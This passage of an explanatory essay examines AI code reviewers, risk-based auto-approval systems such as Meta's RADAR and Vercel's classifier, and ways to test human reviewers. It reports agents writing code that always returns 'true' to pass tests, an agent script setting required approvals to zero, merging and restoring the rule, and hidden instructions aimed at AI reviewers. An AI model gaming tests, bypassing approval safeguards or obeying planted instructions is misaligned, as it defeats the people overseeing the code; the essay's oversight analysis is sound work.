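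Kerner describes a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, that has the same gap. In it, 74% of respondents said that a person always or usually verified what an AI review tool flagged, but only 22% said their organizations tracked defects that reached users. Most of these organizations would therefore have trouble finding out how much their AI reviewers missed.

### What a clean AI review proves

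An AI review with no complaints is weak evidence that code is correct. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 agent-written changes to Django, a framework for building websites. Each model worked at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work it does before answering. All the changes had passed a standard benchmark's tests, but stricter tests and a manual check showed 55 were wrong.

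The AI reviewers accepted fewer wrong changes at higher effort. The largest model, Opus, accepted 67% of them at low effort and 45% at high effort, the lowest rate of any setting. The smallest, Haiku, went from 78% to 51%. Across all nine combinations of model and effort, the reviewers accepted about 59% of the wrong changes and 91% of the correct ones. Shen and colleagues estimate that roughly one in six Django changes that pass the benchmark is wrong. At that rate, a reviewer with these average acceptance rates would reduce the share of wrong changes among those accepted from 16.7% to about 11.4%.

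These were hard cases, because the original tests had already removed the obvious failures. Shen and colleagues also caution that for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked, so some of the acceptances may have been reasonable. A person should still read the code when an AI reviewer finds nothing, and a team that lets AI approve changes on its own needs to choose those changes carefully.

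### When the same model writes and reviews

In LeadDev's survey, 47% of respondents work at organizations that rely on agents to review code those same agents wrote. The same model may not do both the writing and the reviewing, because one product can use several models. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells a separate AI reviewer, so it benefits if this practice worries people.

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.8 million agent-written pull requests in public records, of which 248,641 (8.8%) had a detectable AI review. Some AI reviews will have escaped detection. In 84% of the pull requests with a detected AI review, the product that wrote the code also reviewed it.

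Correlated errors, where the writer and the reviewer tend to miss the same things, could undermine a second check. As an invented example, suppose an agent's drafts contain 100 defects, of which its model can recognize 70. The agent checks its own work and removes 60 of those 70, so 40 defects reach review. A fresh copy of the same model, working at the same rate, finds about nine of the remaining ten that it can recognize and none of the other 30. A different model that finds 60% of defects of every kind would find 24 of the 40. Both models would find 60 of the 100 defects in the original drafts, but the first has already removed most of the ones it can recognize.

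Real models differ less than the two in this example. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they come from the same developer or share a base architecture. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. If this trend continues, a second model will be a less independent check as models improve, though each model will also make fewer mistakes. The first study used mostly multiple-choice questions, so its figures can't be applied directly to code review.

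Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested AI reviewers on 30 pieces of AI-generated work containing 150 planted errors. Ten of the pieces were code, and the rest were tutorials and presentation scripts. Two separate reviews by the model that had generated the work found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by GPT-5.4, from a different developer, found 56.7%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from adding a stronger reviewer rather than from using different models. A cheaper model from another developer did no better than the model that had generated the work.

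The errors were also planted, so they weren't necessarily the kind the original model tends to make or overlook, and those are the main worry about self-review. Some of the records were also poor, and Song excluded one set of same-model reviews because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files.

*Style, Not Self* (2026) suggests that when models favour their own code, a tendency sometimes used to explain the risk of self-review, they are mostly responding to style. Claude Haiku chose its own solutions over DeepSeek's 75% of the time, but Gemini and DeepSeek also preferred Claude's in about 64% of cases. Much of the difference came from a preference for documented code. The models were choosing between two solutions, not looking for defects, but the result raises the possibility that neat comments make any AI reviewer more likely to accept faulty code.

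Switching review models can't supply missing information about what the code should do. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small experiments with five Python functions, each containing one planted bug. When Claude reviewed them without a statement of what the code should do, it found some bugs every time and others never. One function, which calculated interest rates between known points, was tidy and logical but used the wrong method. In all five reviews of it, Claude questioned a different detail and declared the function correct. Detection rates for a panel of four models from three families also ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug.

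Any reviewer, human or AI, would need the original request or the business rule to catch such a bug. Giving the AI reviewer that material may therefore help more than replacing it with another company's model. For the discount codes, any competent reviewer could have spotted the bug given a written rule that subscription payments must happen on their due date.

### Before or after the person reads

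Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI review only after the reviewer has submitted their own comments, but developers may not like that. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) compared two tools at WirelessCar, a Swedish software company. One presented an AI review at the start, and the other answered questions on demand. Developers generally preferred to have the review first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. This finding is about preference, and reviewers may prefer AI comments precisely because they reduce the need to search.

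A team can avoid much of the conflict by running the AI review before it asks for a human one. The author, or the author's agent, deals with the comments, and the reviewer receives the corrected diff without a list of findings to follow, as long as the tool doesn't leave its old comments on the page. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 69% of respondents had used or seen AI review at this stage, and they rated it the most helpful of the AI strategies.

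A reviewer facing a change of several thousand lines may need guidance before reading any of it. They could use the original request and the list of changed files to write down what might go wrong before opening the summary and any AI comments. A reviewer who had written "what else uses this date?" would be less likely to accept "improves date handling" as an answer.

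## Sending only riskier changes to human reviewers

A team can also save its reviewers' time by sending them only the riskier changes. Software estimates the risk of each change, approves those that look safe and leaves the rest to people. Bhati (2026) argues for this sorting in *Beyond Code Generation* because a documentation fix needs much less checking than a change that could bring down a service.

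Many of these systems use a risk score, a model's estimate of how likely a change is to cause an incident such as an outage. RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) is the most fully described of them. Adams and colleagues presented it in May 2026 as Meta's response to its growing review queues.

### How RADAR handles a change

RADAR is meant for changes of low to medium complexity, so it would not approve a 4,000-line feature. It can only clear smaller changes out of the queue so that people have time for the feature. A change written by an agent goes through six steps:

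1. **Source.** RADAR identifies where the change came from. Many come from RACER, a Meta agent that works from "runbooks", which are stored instructions for one type of task, such as removing unused code.
2. **Eligibility.** Some code always needs a person, including open-source code and code that falls under financial-reporting law. A runbook also needs a clean record over the past 60 days, with no production incidents, few reverts, few rejections by people and enough landed changes for the record to mean something.
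3. **Risk score.** A model ranks the change against others by its predicted chance of causing an incident. The change continues only if it ranks among the safest.
4. **AI review.** A language model reads the code and sorts each edit into categories. It must report a confidence of at least 8 out of 10 and find no risk signal, such as a logic error, a security weakness or a substantial change of structure.
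5. **Deterministic checks.** Conventional software, including the automated tests, must report no blocking problem.
6. **Delayed landing.** The approved change waits for a set period, during which a person can still reject it.

A change that fails any step goes to a human reviewer. RADAR also caps each runbook at between 10 and 2,000 changes a day, which limits the harm a faulty runbook can do before somebody notices.

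The threshold for the risk score depends on the source:

| Source of the change | Required risk rank | Main reason for trusting the source |
|---|---|---|
| Program applying a fixed rule | None | People approved the rule itself |
| Agent, trusted task type | Safest 50% | Clean 60-day record |
| Agent, other task types | Safest 20% | Meta has vetted the source |
| Human author | Safest 5% | Author's role and experience |

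These are defaults, and at least one part of Meta effectively skips the score for agents' changes and relies on the AI review. Human authors face the strictest threshold, probably because a person may submit any kind of change, while a runbook does the same narrow job every time. If a person's change passes, it can land immediately and a colleague reviews it afterwards. Changes that pass a stricter check can skip that later review too.

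The AI reviewer's confidence score is the least transparent part of the process. Adams and colleagues don't report how often reviews with a score of 8 or more turn out to be wrong, so a score of 8 can't be read as an 80% chance that the review is right.

### What Meta's results can show

RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them. The changes it reviewed had one third the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth the rate of production incidents.

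RADAR selects the safest changes, so the comparison doesn't show that skipping human review is harmless. A large gap would appear even if people reviewed everything. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024), which introduced an earlier version of Meta's score, found that the riskier half of changes contained 84.6% of those that caused incidents. This means the safer half had less than a fifth of the riskier half's incident rate before RADAR existed. RADAR narrows the selection further by excluding sensitive code and any runbook with a recent incident. The AI review may also have caught some bad changes, but its contribution is unknown because Meta didn't assign changes to RADAR at random.

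The rates also use all reviewed changes as the denominator, including the 203,570 that RADAR didn't land. If none of those landed another way, they could not have caused harm, and the revert rate among landed changes would be about 1.6 times as high, which is still about half the rate for other changes.

Meta also loosened the score threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues conclude that this did not make RADAR less safe, but they publish only overall rates, not separate rates for before and after Meta loosened the threshold.

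Adams and colleagues report that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which is impossible because a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. They may mean that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, or 4.3 times as long, which would make the reduction about 77%.

The small absolute number of incidents is better evidence for RADAR than the comparison. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of Meta's changes that cause outages at about two in a thousand. One fiftieth of that is four in 100,000, or about 21 incidents among all the changes RADAR reviewed. If human reviewers had spent ten minutes on each landed change and prevented half of those incidents, they would have worked about 55,000 hours, or roughly 5,000 hours per incident prevented. These rough figures leave out faults that never became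 recorded incidents, but they suggest that human review of these changes would be a poor use of time.

### Where a reviewer's time finds the most

Adams and colleagues give the example of a version of their risk score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If a company produces 10,000 changes and 20 of them would cause incidents, the score flags 1,000 changes, including 12 of those 20, while a random 1,000 would include two on average.

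Suppose also that a reviewer who spends an hour on a bad change has a 50% chance of recognizing it as bad. The third row of the table uses the earlier illustrative model of reading speed to estimate what happens when reviewers spread the same 1,000 hours over all the changes.

| What reviewers read | Hours | Bad changes they see | Bad changes they catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 flagged changes | 1,000 | 12 | 6 |
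| 1,000 changes chosen at random | 1,000 | 2 | 1 |
| All 10,000, for six minutes each | 1,000 | 20 | 1.3 |
| All 10,000, for an hour each | 10,000 | 20 | 10 |

Reviewers catch six times as many bad changes in the flagged group as they would in the same number of hours on a random group. But 14 of the 20 bad changes still get through, eight because the score didn't flag them and six because the reviewer missed them. Compared with reading every change closely, the company saves 9,000 hours and lets four more bad changes through. The value of that trade depends on how much harm those four do.

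The 60% may be too high. In the 2024 study, flagging the riskiest 10% caught 27.9% of incidents with a simple statistical model and about 42% with a language model. Liu and colleagues also report over 40%. At 42%, reviewers would see about eight bad changes and catch four, still four times as many as in a random group.

The benefit also depends on how common bad changes are. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) describes a risk classifier at Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, based on incident reports linked to the changes that caused them. About 5% of Prime Video's changes led to incidents, 25 times Meta's rate, though the two companies may count incidents differently. If a score there also flagged 10% of changes and caught 60% of the bad ones, 300 of every 1,000 flagged changes would be bad.

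When incidents are as rare as they are at Meta, reviewers seldom see a bad change even among those flagged. In the example, 988 of the 1,000 flagged changes are harmless, so a reviewer sees a bad one about once in 83 reviews instead of once in 500. The low-prevalence effect could therefore persist, and reviewers may learn to treat flags as false alarms.

A more specific warning might help. Liu and colleagues had Meta's model highlight the two blocks of each change that most influenced its score. In changes that had caused outages, the highlights covered only 26% of the changed lines but included the lines responsible 54% of the time. According to the illustrative model, that accuracy justifies spending more time on the highlighted lines but not ignoring the others.

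A threshold that flags a fixed share of changes also creates more work as output grows. Anthropic (2026) reports in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* that its merges rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 in September. Flagging 10% would have required about 250 human reviews a day in May and more than 3,000 in September. To stay at 250 reviews a day, Anthropic would have had to flag fewer than 1% of changes, so reviewers would have seen a smaller share of the bad ones.

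### Results at other companies

Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* offers a fairer comparison than Meta's. Vercel, which hosts websites, used a language model to label every pull request in one large repository as high or low risk. Changes to payments, security or infrastructure count as high risk and need human review. The company first ran the classifier silently, then showed its labels to engineers, and finally let it approve low-risk changes.

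Vercel let authors request review of changes labeled low-risk, so it could compare reviewed and unreviewed changes with that label. None of the 671 unreviewed changes was reverted, compared with two of the 513 reviewed ones. The test was too small to detect a difference in revert rates, though Vercel concludes that skipping review made no measurable difference. If review had no effect, there would still be about a 19% chance that both reverts fell in the reviewed group. Detecting a doubling of the revert rate from 0.4% to 0.8% would take roughly 5,800 changes in each group. Authors may also have requested review for the changes they were unsure about.

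*Review is the bottleneck now* (North, 2026) describes a similar system at the backup company Rewind. Rewind grades changes by what could go wrong, not by their length, because even a 12-line database change could lock a table of 50 million rows and stop the service. A person must always review changes to passwords, encryption or the approval rules themselves, whatever the AI reviewers conclude.

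When people also reviewed changes that Rewind's system had approved, they agreed with it about 99% of the time, but a reviewer who approves everything would agree 100% of the time. The figure would mean more if the people had reviewed the changes without seeing the system's verdict and Rewind had shown that they could recognize bad changes. Rewind also found no reverts or incidents linked to these approvals, but the data covered only two weeks, including one in which the system's verdicts had no effect.

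At Anthropic, the Claude Code team uses a classifier to decide whether a change needs approval from nobody, one person or two. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) reports that the team's merged pull requests more than doubled between June and September, while the share it had to revert fell by more than 40%. If the figures were exactly double and 40%, the number of reverts would still have risen by a fifth. The team also uses other safeguards, such as AI review, gradual release and fast rollback, so the fall in the revert rate can't be credited to the classifier alone.

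These systems are spreading beyond the companies that built them. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that PyTorch, an open-source AI library, now has its own version of RADAR for changes by its maintainers. Smith's *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests* (2026) reports that GitHub's Copilot became able to approve pull requests in September.

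Teams that adopt such tools can switch off human review by accident. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, the documentation for a tool that sets how many people must approve a change, warns of several ways this can happen. A rule that requires one person may count the author as that person. A rule that lets Claude approve a change doesn't by itself start an AI review, so Claude may approve code that neither a person nor an AI has reviewed.

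### How routing by risk fails

A score that learns from past incidents may miss a new kind of danger. Meta's tool lists past incidents caused by files in the change as one reason for a high score, but a new service has no such history. Vercel's classifier labels a change as low risk when it finds no evidence of risk, so a change with a danger it doesn't recognize gets the same label as a harmless edit. The AI review may not help, because AI reviewers often miss the same problems as the agents that write the code.

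Changes that look safe separately can also be dangerous together. Suppose an agent working on an online shop adds a way to skip the address check but leaves it switched off. Vercel would probably treat that as low risk, as it does other switched-off features. A week later, another agent sees that test orders are slow and switches the feature on by changing one word in a settings file. Customers' parcels can now go to unchecked addresses. To catch this, the team would have to score related changes together and treat switching a feature on as seriously as writing it.

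Authors may also shape their changes to get a lower risk score. Meta's tool advises them to submit smaller changes, write fuller test plans and add a second reviewer. This is sensible advice, but an author who splits a risky change into five parts may get five low scores for the same code. An agent rewarded for getting work merged could learn to do this without intending to deceive. Rules that don't depend on a model's judgement are harder to get around. Vercel, for example, requires human review of any change to 100 or more files and never automatically approves work by first-time contributors.

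PyTorch (2026) said it would limit automatic approval to maintainers because the method is "predicated on trust of the author". That safeguard is weaker when a maintainer submits an agent's code without reading it.

Human reviewers now receive mostly hard cases. At Vercel, the average reviewer's load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five, but review time probably fell by a smaller proportion. If an easy change takes five minutes to review and a hard one takes an hour, removing eight easy changes from a week of 13 saves 40 minutes out of five hours and 40 minutes. Reviewers also lose the easy changes that help newcomers learn the code.

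The extra time helped Vercel's reviewers in some ways. They got to large high-risk changes after 9.0 hours instead of 24.7, and the share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%, though the warning that Vercel's agent posts on these changes may have prompted some of those concerns. But by Vercel's own measure, reviewers rubber-stamped high-risk changes almost as often as before (11.9%, down from 12.4%). In one case, the classifier correctly flagged a change to how the site redirects visitors, but a person approved it and it caused an incident.

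### Random sampling of automatically approved changes

If people read only flagged changes, they find out which risky changes the score missed only when something breaks. The usual fix is to have someone closely read a random sample of the automatically approved changes. Adams and colleagues describe monitoring incidents and reverts, but not random sampling. Rewind reads a sample of its AI reviewer's comments every quarter, which can reveal a change in the reviewer's behaviour, but finding faults the reviewer overlooked would require reading the code as well.

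Sampling is better at detecting a large failure than at measuring a small one. In the earlier example, 8 of the 9,000 unflagged changes are bad. If reviewers read a random 300 and recognize half of the bad changes they see, they have only about a 13% chance of finding any. Even if they found none, the earlier rule of 3/n would give the team 95% confidence only that fewer than 1% of the unflagged changes are bad ones that reviewers would recognize. Because reviewers miss half of the bad changes they see, up to 2% of the unflagged changes could be bad, which is 180 changes instead of eight.

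If the score stopped working after the company started a new type of project, and 5% of unflagged changes were bad, the same sample of 300 would contain about 15 bad changes. Reviewers would find seven or eight of them, so the team would learn of the problem without waiting for an outage. The team can also check for a more common error, such as changes that should have gone to a person in the first place. A sample of 300 is large enough to show whether the system misroutes 5% of changes.

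A team can get more from the same reading time by sampling some groups more heavily. Suppose 900 of the 9,000 unflagged changes scored just below the threshold or came from new projects. The team could read 180 of those and 120 of the other 8,100. Each bad change that reviewers find then counts as

1 ÷ the chance that the team would have sampled it.

A bad change found in the smaller group counts as five, and one found in the larger group counts as about 68. The total is still an unbiased estimate of the number of bad changes among all 9,000, except that it misses those that reviewers read but fail to recognize. Leaving out the larger group would avoid 120 readings, but the team would learn nothing about changes scored as entirely safe.

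Reviewers shouldn't know that the system has already approved a change, or they may assume it is fine. A team can mix sampled changes into the ordinary queue without a label, which also gives reviewers some easier work between hard cases.

If the team draws the sample before merging, it can also run an experiment that neither Meta nor Vercel reported, sending a random half of the approved changes to human reviewers, merging the rest directly and comparing the outcomes. At about 230 automatic merges a week, Vercel would need around a year to collect the 11,600 changes required to detect a doubling of its revert rate. RADAR has reviewed as many as 25,000 changes in a day, so Meta could collect that many within a few days, though it would need far more to compare rates of rare events such as production incidents.

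## Testing whether human approval works, and the dispute over keeping it

Random sampling shows a team whether its software sends the right changes to people, but not whether those people would stop a bad change. To find that out, the team has to plant defects that the reviewers don't know about, or compare what separate readers find in the same code.

### Seeded defects

If a team plants 20 defects in agent-written changes over a few months and its reviewers find six, the estimated detection rate is 30%. With so few defects, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 52%, so reviewers may be missing anywhere from about half to 85% of such defects.

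| Defects planted | Defects found | Estimated detection rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 30% | 15% to 52% |
| 80 | 24 | 30% | 21% to 41% |
| 200 | 60 | 30% | 24% to 37% |

Twenty seeded defects are enough to refute a belief that reviewers catch nearly everything, but too few to show whether a new practice has helped. To reliably detect a rise in the catch rate from 30% to 50%, the team would need about 93 seeds before the change and 93 after, which would take just over three years at five a month. Scores for individuals are even less reliable. A good reviewer who finds 60% of defects would find two or fewer out of five nearly a third of the time, so a small team should measure itself as a whole.

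A reviewer who objects to every change will find every seed, so the team should also record how often reviewers object to changes without seeds. The team should count a seed as found only if the reviewer's response would have kept it out of the shared code.

Planted defects need to resemble the ones that reach reviewers. A swapped operator that breaks the tests is useless because the tests would catch it before review. The team's own history is probably the best source, since defects that previously got past review can be planted in new changes. The description of each change should also be what an agent would have written in good faith. Even then, the result applies only to the kinds of defect the team planted.

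Keeping seeded defects from being merged is harder than planting them. The team can list the seeded changes outside the repository and have the merge software hold any listed change after approval, but this only works if agents can't change or bypass that software. At the London start-up Bashi AI, Manji found that agent sessions had issued every branch protection change recorded in the transcripts. Once, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged a pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. Any seeded defect in that pull request would have been merged. A team that can't rule this out would be safer planting defects in a copy of the repository, although reviewers may then guess that they are being tested.

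Reviewers should agree to the programme in advance, but not know which changes contain seeded faults. In 2021, Linux kernel maintainers stopped accepting contributions from the University of Minnesota, where researchers had earlier submitted deliberately faulty patches without the maintainers' consent.

### The example of baggage screening

Airports have tested their screeners this way for more than two decades. Threat image projection software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports the threat, the software identifies it as fictional and removes it, and the screener then checks the real bag. The software also reports when the screener misses the threat.

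The projected threats also make targets more common and give screeners feedback. In Wolfe's laboratory work, that combination reduced the low-prevalence effect. Seeded defects might likewise keep code reviewers looking for faults.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend testing people who oversee AI agents with planted errors, which they call canaries. Someone who misses a canary could be given a break, a different task or more training. The paper is a position paper and doesn't test the idea.

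Seeding is harder in code review than in baggage screening. A screener looks at a bag for seconds and can see many fictional threats in a month, whereas a reviewer may spend an hour on a seeded change that the team then throws away. Screening software can also choose from a library of known weapons, while nobody has a comparable library of the ways a program can be wrong.

### Second readers and later incidents

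A team can estimate a reviewer's detection rate without planting defects by having a second person audit a sample of the reviewed changes. The auditor should closely read the version the agent first submitted, without the reviewer's corrections or comments. If the auditor finds ten defects and the reviewer had found six of them, the reviewer's detection rate is roughly 60%.

The two lists can also give an estimate of what both people missed. Biologists who want to count the fish in a lake catch some, mark them, release them and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Researchers applied this method, capture-recapture, to software inspections in the 1990s. If the first reader finds n₁ defects, the second finds n₂, and m appear on both lists, then

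estimated total = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m.

If the reviewer found 12 defects and the auditor found 10, and 6 of these were the same, the estimated total is 20. Together they found 16 different defects, so about 4 remain.

The formula assumes that the readers work independently and that every defect is equally easy to find. Suppose a set of changes contains 20 obvious defects and 20 subtle ones, and each reader finds 80% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Each would find 18, with 13 in common, and the formula would give a total of about 25. Since the readers found 23 different defects, the team would conclude that about two were left, when there were 17. The estimate is therefore closer to a minimum. It becomes less accurate still if both readers have seen the same AI review, because they will tend to find what it flagged.

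A third check is to trace each incident to the change that introduced the fault, and then to the approval. These records are poor evidence about individual reviewers. At Meta's rate of about two outages per thousand changes, someone who approved 500 typical changes a year would expect one outage and have a 26% chance of two or more through luck alone. The records are more useful for learning what kinds of defect get past review, and the team can use those as the next seeds.

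Manji also describes a simple check on whether the approval rules were operating at all. It determines, for every merged pull request, whether someone other than the author had approved the exact version that the team merged, and whether the required test had already passed on that version. In the company's first ten weeks, only 103 of 391 merges met both conditions. After the company enforced the rules in October, all 263 merges into its main codebase did, including the 71 that rested only on agent-submitted approvals, so a perfect score on this check does not show that anyone read the code.

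### Measures that are easy to collect

Approval times, comment counts and approval rates are easier to gather than evidence that reviewers stop bad changes, but they are also easy to game. A reviewer can lengthen the approval time by leaving the page open, and an agent can write the comments. If managers distrust high approval rates, a reviewer can reject a few changes at random without getting any better at stopping bad ones. Newman and colleagues give a similar warning about productivity metrics such as lines of code and pull-request counts, which they say AI makes "trivial to game".

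Approval metrics can be misleading even when nobody is gaming them. After the rule on approvals took effect at Bashi AI, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals because someone had changed the branch after it was approved. In 29 cases, the change only brought the branch up to date with the main codebase. One engineer said that approving an unchanged diff again took "close to zero effort", as it should, but a dashboard that looked for very fast approvals would flag the second approval.

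Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for combinations of signs, such as review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. These may help a team decide where to look more closely. They also acknowledge that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and is subject to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people are rewarded for meeting it. Seeded defects have the same problem. If pay depends on finding them, reviewers will learn what the seeds look like and look less carefully at everything else.

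### Practices meant to keep reviewers attentive

Several proposals aim to slow the decline in scrutiny. None has been tested in a controlled study on agent-written code, so the evidence for each is indirect.

Yu and colleagues recommend limiting how much of an agent's work one person reviews, since approval rates rose as reviewers gained experience. They did not test whether rotating reviewers prevents this, or measure the drawback of doing so. Most reviews come from people who already know the code, and a fresh reviewer who doesn't know that payments depend on a shared date function may miss more than a bored one who does.

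Yu and colleagues also suggest an audit when a reviewer has approved many changes in a row. But careful reviewers can have long runs too. If 98% of an agent's changes deserve approval, a reviewer who judges them all correctly has a better than one-in-three chance of approving the next 50. A reviewer who knows about the audit can also end a run by rejecting something trivial. Random audits avoid both problems because they don't depend on the length of a run.

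Requiring reviewers to write a sentence on what they examined might force some thought, but an agent can write that sentence too. A team could instead ask for the result of a test outside the diff, such as the boundary value the reviewer tried and what the program did with it. Engineers at Bashi AI found this kind of check useful. Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. They also cite early evidence that people dislike systems that reduce overreliance, so a team should expect complaints.

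A reviewer who has read only the payment code should be able to record a partial approval. GitHub has no setting for this, and at Bashi AI two conditional approvals counted as full ones. Manji's remedy is to put the conditions in a formal request for changes. This makes the record more accurate, but there is no evidence that it makes anyone read more closely.

In **self-review**, the person who directed the agent reads the work before asking anyone else to. This has the best support of the five. Programmers in Kemerer and Paulk's data found more than half of the defects in their own code when they read it slowly, and Cisco's analysts credited authors' preparation for the low defect counts in annotated reviews. But those programmers had written the code themselves. Someone who directed an agent may understand the result less well, and will carry any mistake in the original request into the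 review.

Developers' opinions support the same conclusion. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, self-review ranked first among the strategies that didn't involve AI. Giving reviewers more context on the author's intent was a close second, with 26% of respondents placing it in their top two. Only 3% chose meetings or messages about review culture, although 22% had used them or seen them tried. These rankings reflect how helpful respondents said the strategies were, not their measured effect.

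### The case for dropping human review

Some organizations have concluded that the effort put into human review is better spent elsewhere. StrongDM, which makes software that controls access to company systems, set up a team whose rules include "Code must not be reviewed by humans". According to McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, ordinary tests failed at first because agents took shortcuts, such as writing code that always returned "true". The team now uses scenarios, which describe a user's whole task and often sit outside the codebase, where an agent can't rewrite them to suit its code. An AI model judges what share of the scenario runs would probably satisfy the user. The team also built working copies of services such as Slack and Jira, so it can run thousands of scenarios an hour and test failures that would be dangerous on the real services.

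*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a less absolute experiment at OpenAI, in which Codex wrote all the code for an internal product. In five months, a small team merged about 1,500 pull requests, producing roughly a million lines of code. Human review was optional, which Lopopolo justifies by arguing that when agents work this fast, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". The team averaged about 670 lines per pull request and 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, so reading all the code at 200 lines an hour would have taken each engineer nearly 12 hours a day.

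That depends on the kind of mistake. An awkward screen in an internal tool is easy to correct, but a leak of customer data is not. The team's speed also created extra work. At one stage, engineers spent every Friday cleaning up poor agent-written code, until they wrote their standards down as rules and had agents do the cleaning. Lopopolo says the team doesn't yet know whether the design of an agent-written program will stay coherent over years.

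Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that agents can serve every purpose of review at lower cost, and that having agents write while people approve is a dead end. In his view, reviewers are badly placed to find subtle errors in plausible code, so their approvals become rubber stamps, and the review queue grows as output rises. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code where a named person must answer for the result. In practice, this is close to the risk-based routing that Meta and Vercel already use.

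The most serious objection is that AI builders and AI testers may share blind spots. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that a test is useful because the tester makes different assumptions from the builder, and that these differences shrink when AI does both jobs. Monperrus answers that a team can require agreement between several models and train reviewers to admit uncertainty. StrongDM could add that its copies of outside services, if accurate, provide a reference that doesn't depend on a model's opinion.

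These replies help, but they don't establish that agents can take over the whole job. Different models tend to make the same mistakes, and in Shen and colleagues' study of Django changes, AI reviewers accepted more than half of the incorrect changes. Monperrus also concedes that an attacker could hide instructions to an AI reviewer inside the code, a danger with no complete defence and no equivalent for human readers. McCarthy gives no figures for defects that reached users. But nobody has shown that hurried people would have caught more of the same defects, and a fair comparison would have to give both kinds of reviewer the same changes with deliberately planted defects.

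### The case for requiring it

Newman and colleagues report that guidelines from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice, and Debian, the volunteer project behind a widely used operating system, require human review of every pull request. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* points out that many developers let agents act without asking for approval, with the developer's full permissions and little oversight.

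That description is too strong for Debian, whose members voted in 2026 on eight proposals about AI. Under the winning proposal, recorded in Debian's *General Resolution*, contributors are expected to understand, review and test AI-assisted work before submitting it, and they remain accountable for it. The proposal doesn't mention a second reviewer, so it amounts to a self-review rule. Members preferred it by 251 votes to 139 over a proposal to disallow AI output in direct contributions.

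Requiring approval is much easier than requiring attention. If reviewers have no time, Monperrus would say, the rule produces only the appearance of a check, which people then rely on. Debian's version partly addresses this by putting the duty on the person submitting the work, so someone who can't understand 4,000 lines can submit 400. A volunteer is free to do that, but an employee with a target for merged pull requests may not be. An employer that keeps both the target and the rule encourages rubber-stamping.

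### Moving people to intent, design and tests

A third position keeps people involved but has them decide what the software should do, agree on the design and check that the tests would reveal a failure, while automated tools inspect the code line by line. Most respondents in Newman and colleagues' survey said their reviewing had already moved this way. One engineering manager asks authors to write a plan explaining the design and keep it with the change. Newman and colleagues recommend tools that show the author's intent as prominently as the diff.

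This uses people where they have an advantage, because a reviewer who knows the business can see in seconds that nobody wanted subscription payments to move. A two-page document also leaves the reviewer time to think.

Some defects don't show at that level, however. One developer told Newman and colleagues about an AI-written change that had the right intent and fixed the reported problem, but had a side effect that would have disrupted how people viewed their mail about 99% of the time. The team realized this only after merging the change. Defenders of the approach can reply that line-by-line reading missed the problem too, and that the lasting remedy is a test of how mail is displayed. That reply is reasonable for effects somebody has thought of, but to catch the rest, a team still needs people who know the code well enough to suspect trouble, and reviewing only designs may leave it without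 them. Agarwal and colleagues, whose theory draws on what practitioners have written, propose as a claim to test that focusing on high-level intent reduces even attentive reviewers' understanding of the code.

### Review as accountability and shared knowledge

Others want to keep people in review mainly for accountability and a shared understanding of the code. Newman and colleagues summarize *Accountability in code review* (Alami, Jensen and Ernst, 2025) as finding that AI review tools weaken the collective accountability of peer review, partly because nobody owes an AI reviewer anything in return. A developer quoted by Engineering Enablement, the DX newsletter, said, "my approval puts my name on it." According to the newsletter, each decision to skip a review may be sensible, but together they can leave a team unable to explain its own software during an outage.

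Newman and colleagues found some support for this. Of their respondents, 62% agreed that review now felt less like an opportunity for mentoring, and 19% disagreed. Respondents were more divided on whether review had become less valuable for understanding the codebase, with 43% agreeing and 38% disagreeing.

Monperrus thinks agents can transfer knowledge better, by writing explanations and updating documentation whenever a change merges. He accepts that teams would lose informal conversation and suggests replacing it with pair programming and mentoring. But an explanation helps only someone who reads it, and review at least gives somebody a reason to. The learning could still happen after the merge, for example if a team discusses a routine change the following week. Shared knowledge is therefore a reason for people to read some of the code, but a weaker reason to make every change wait until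 they have.

### What an approver can fairly answer for

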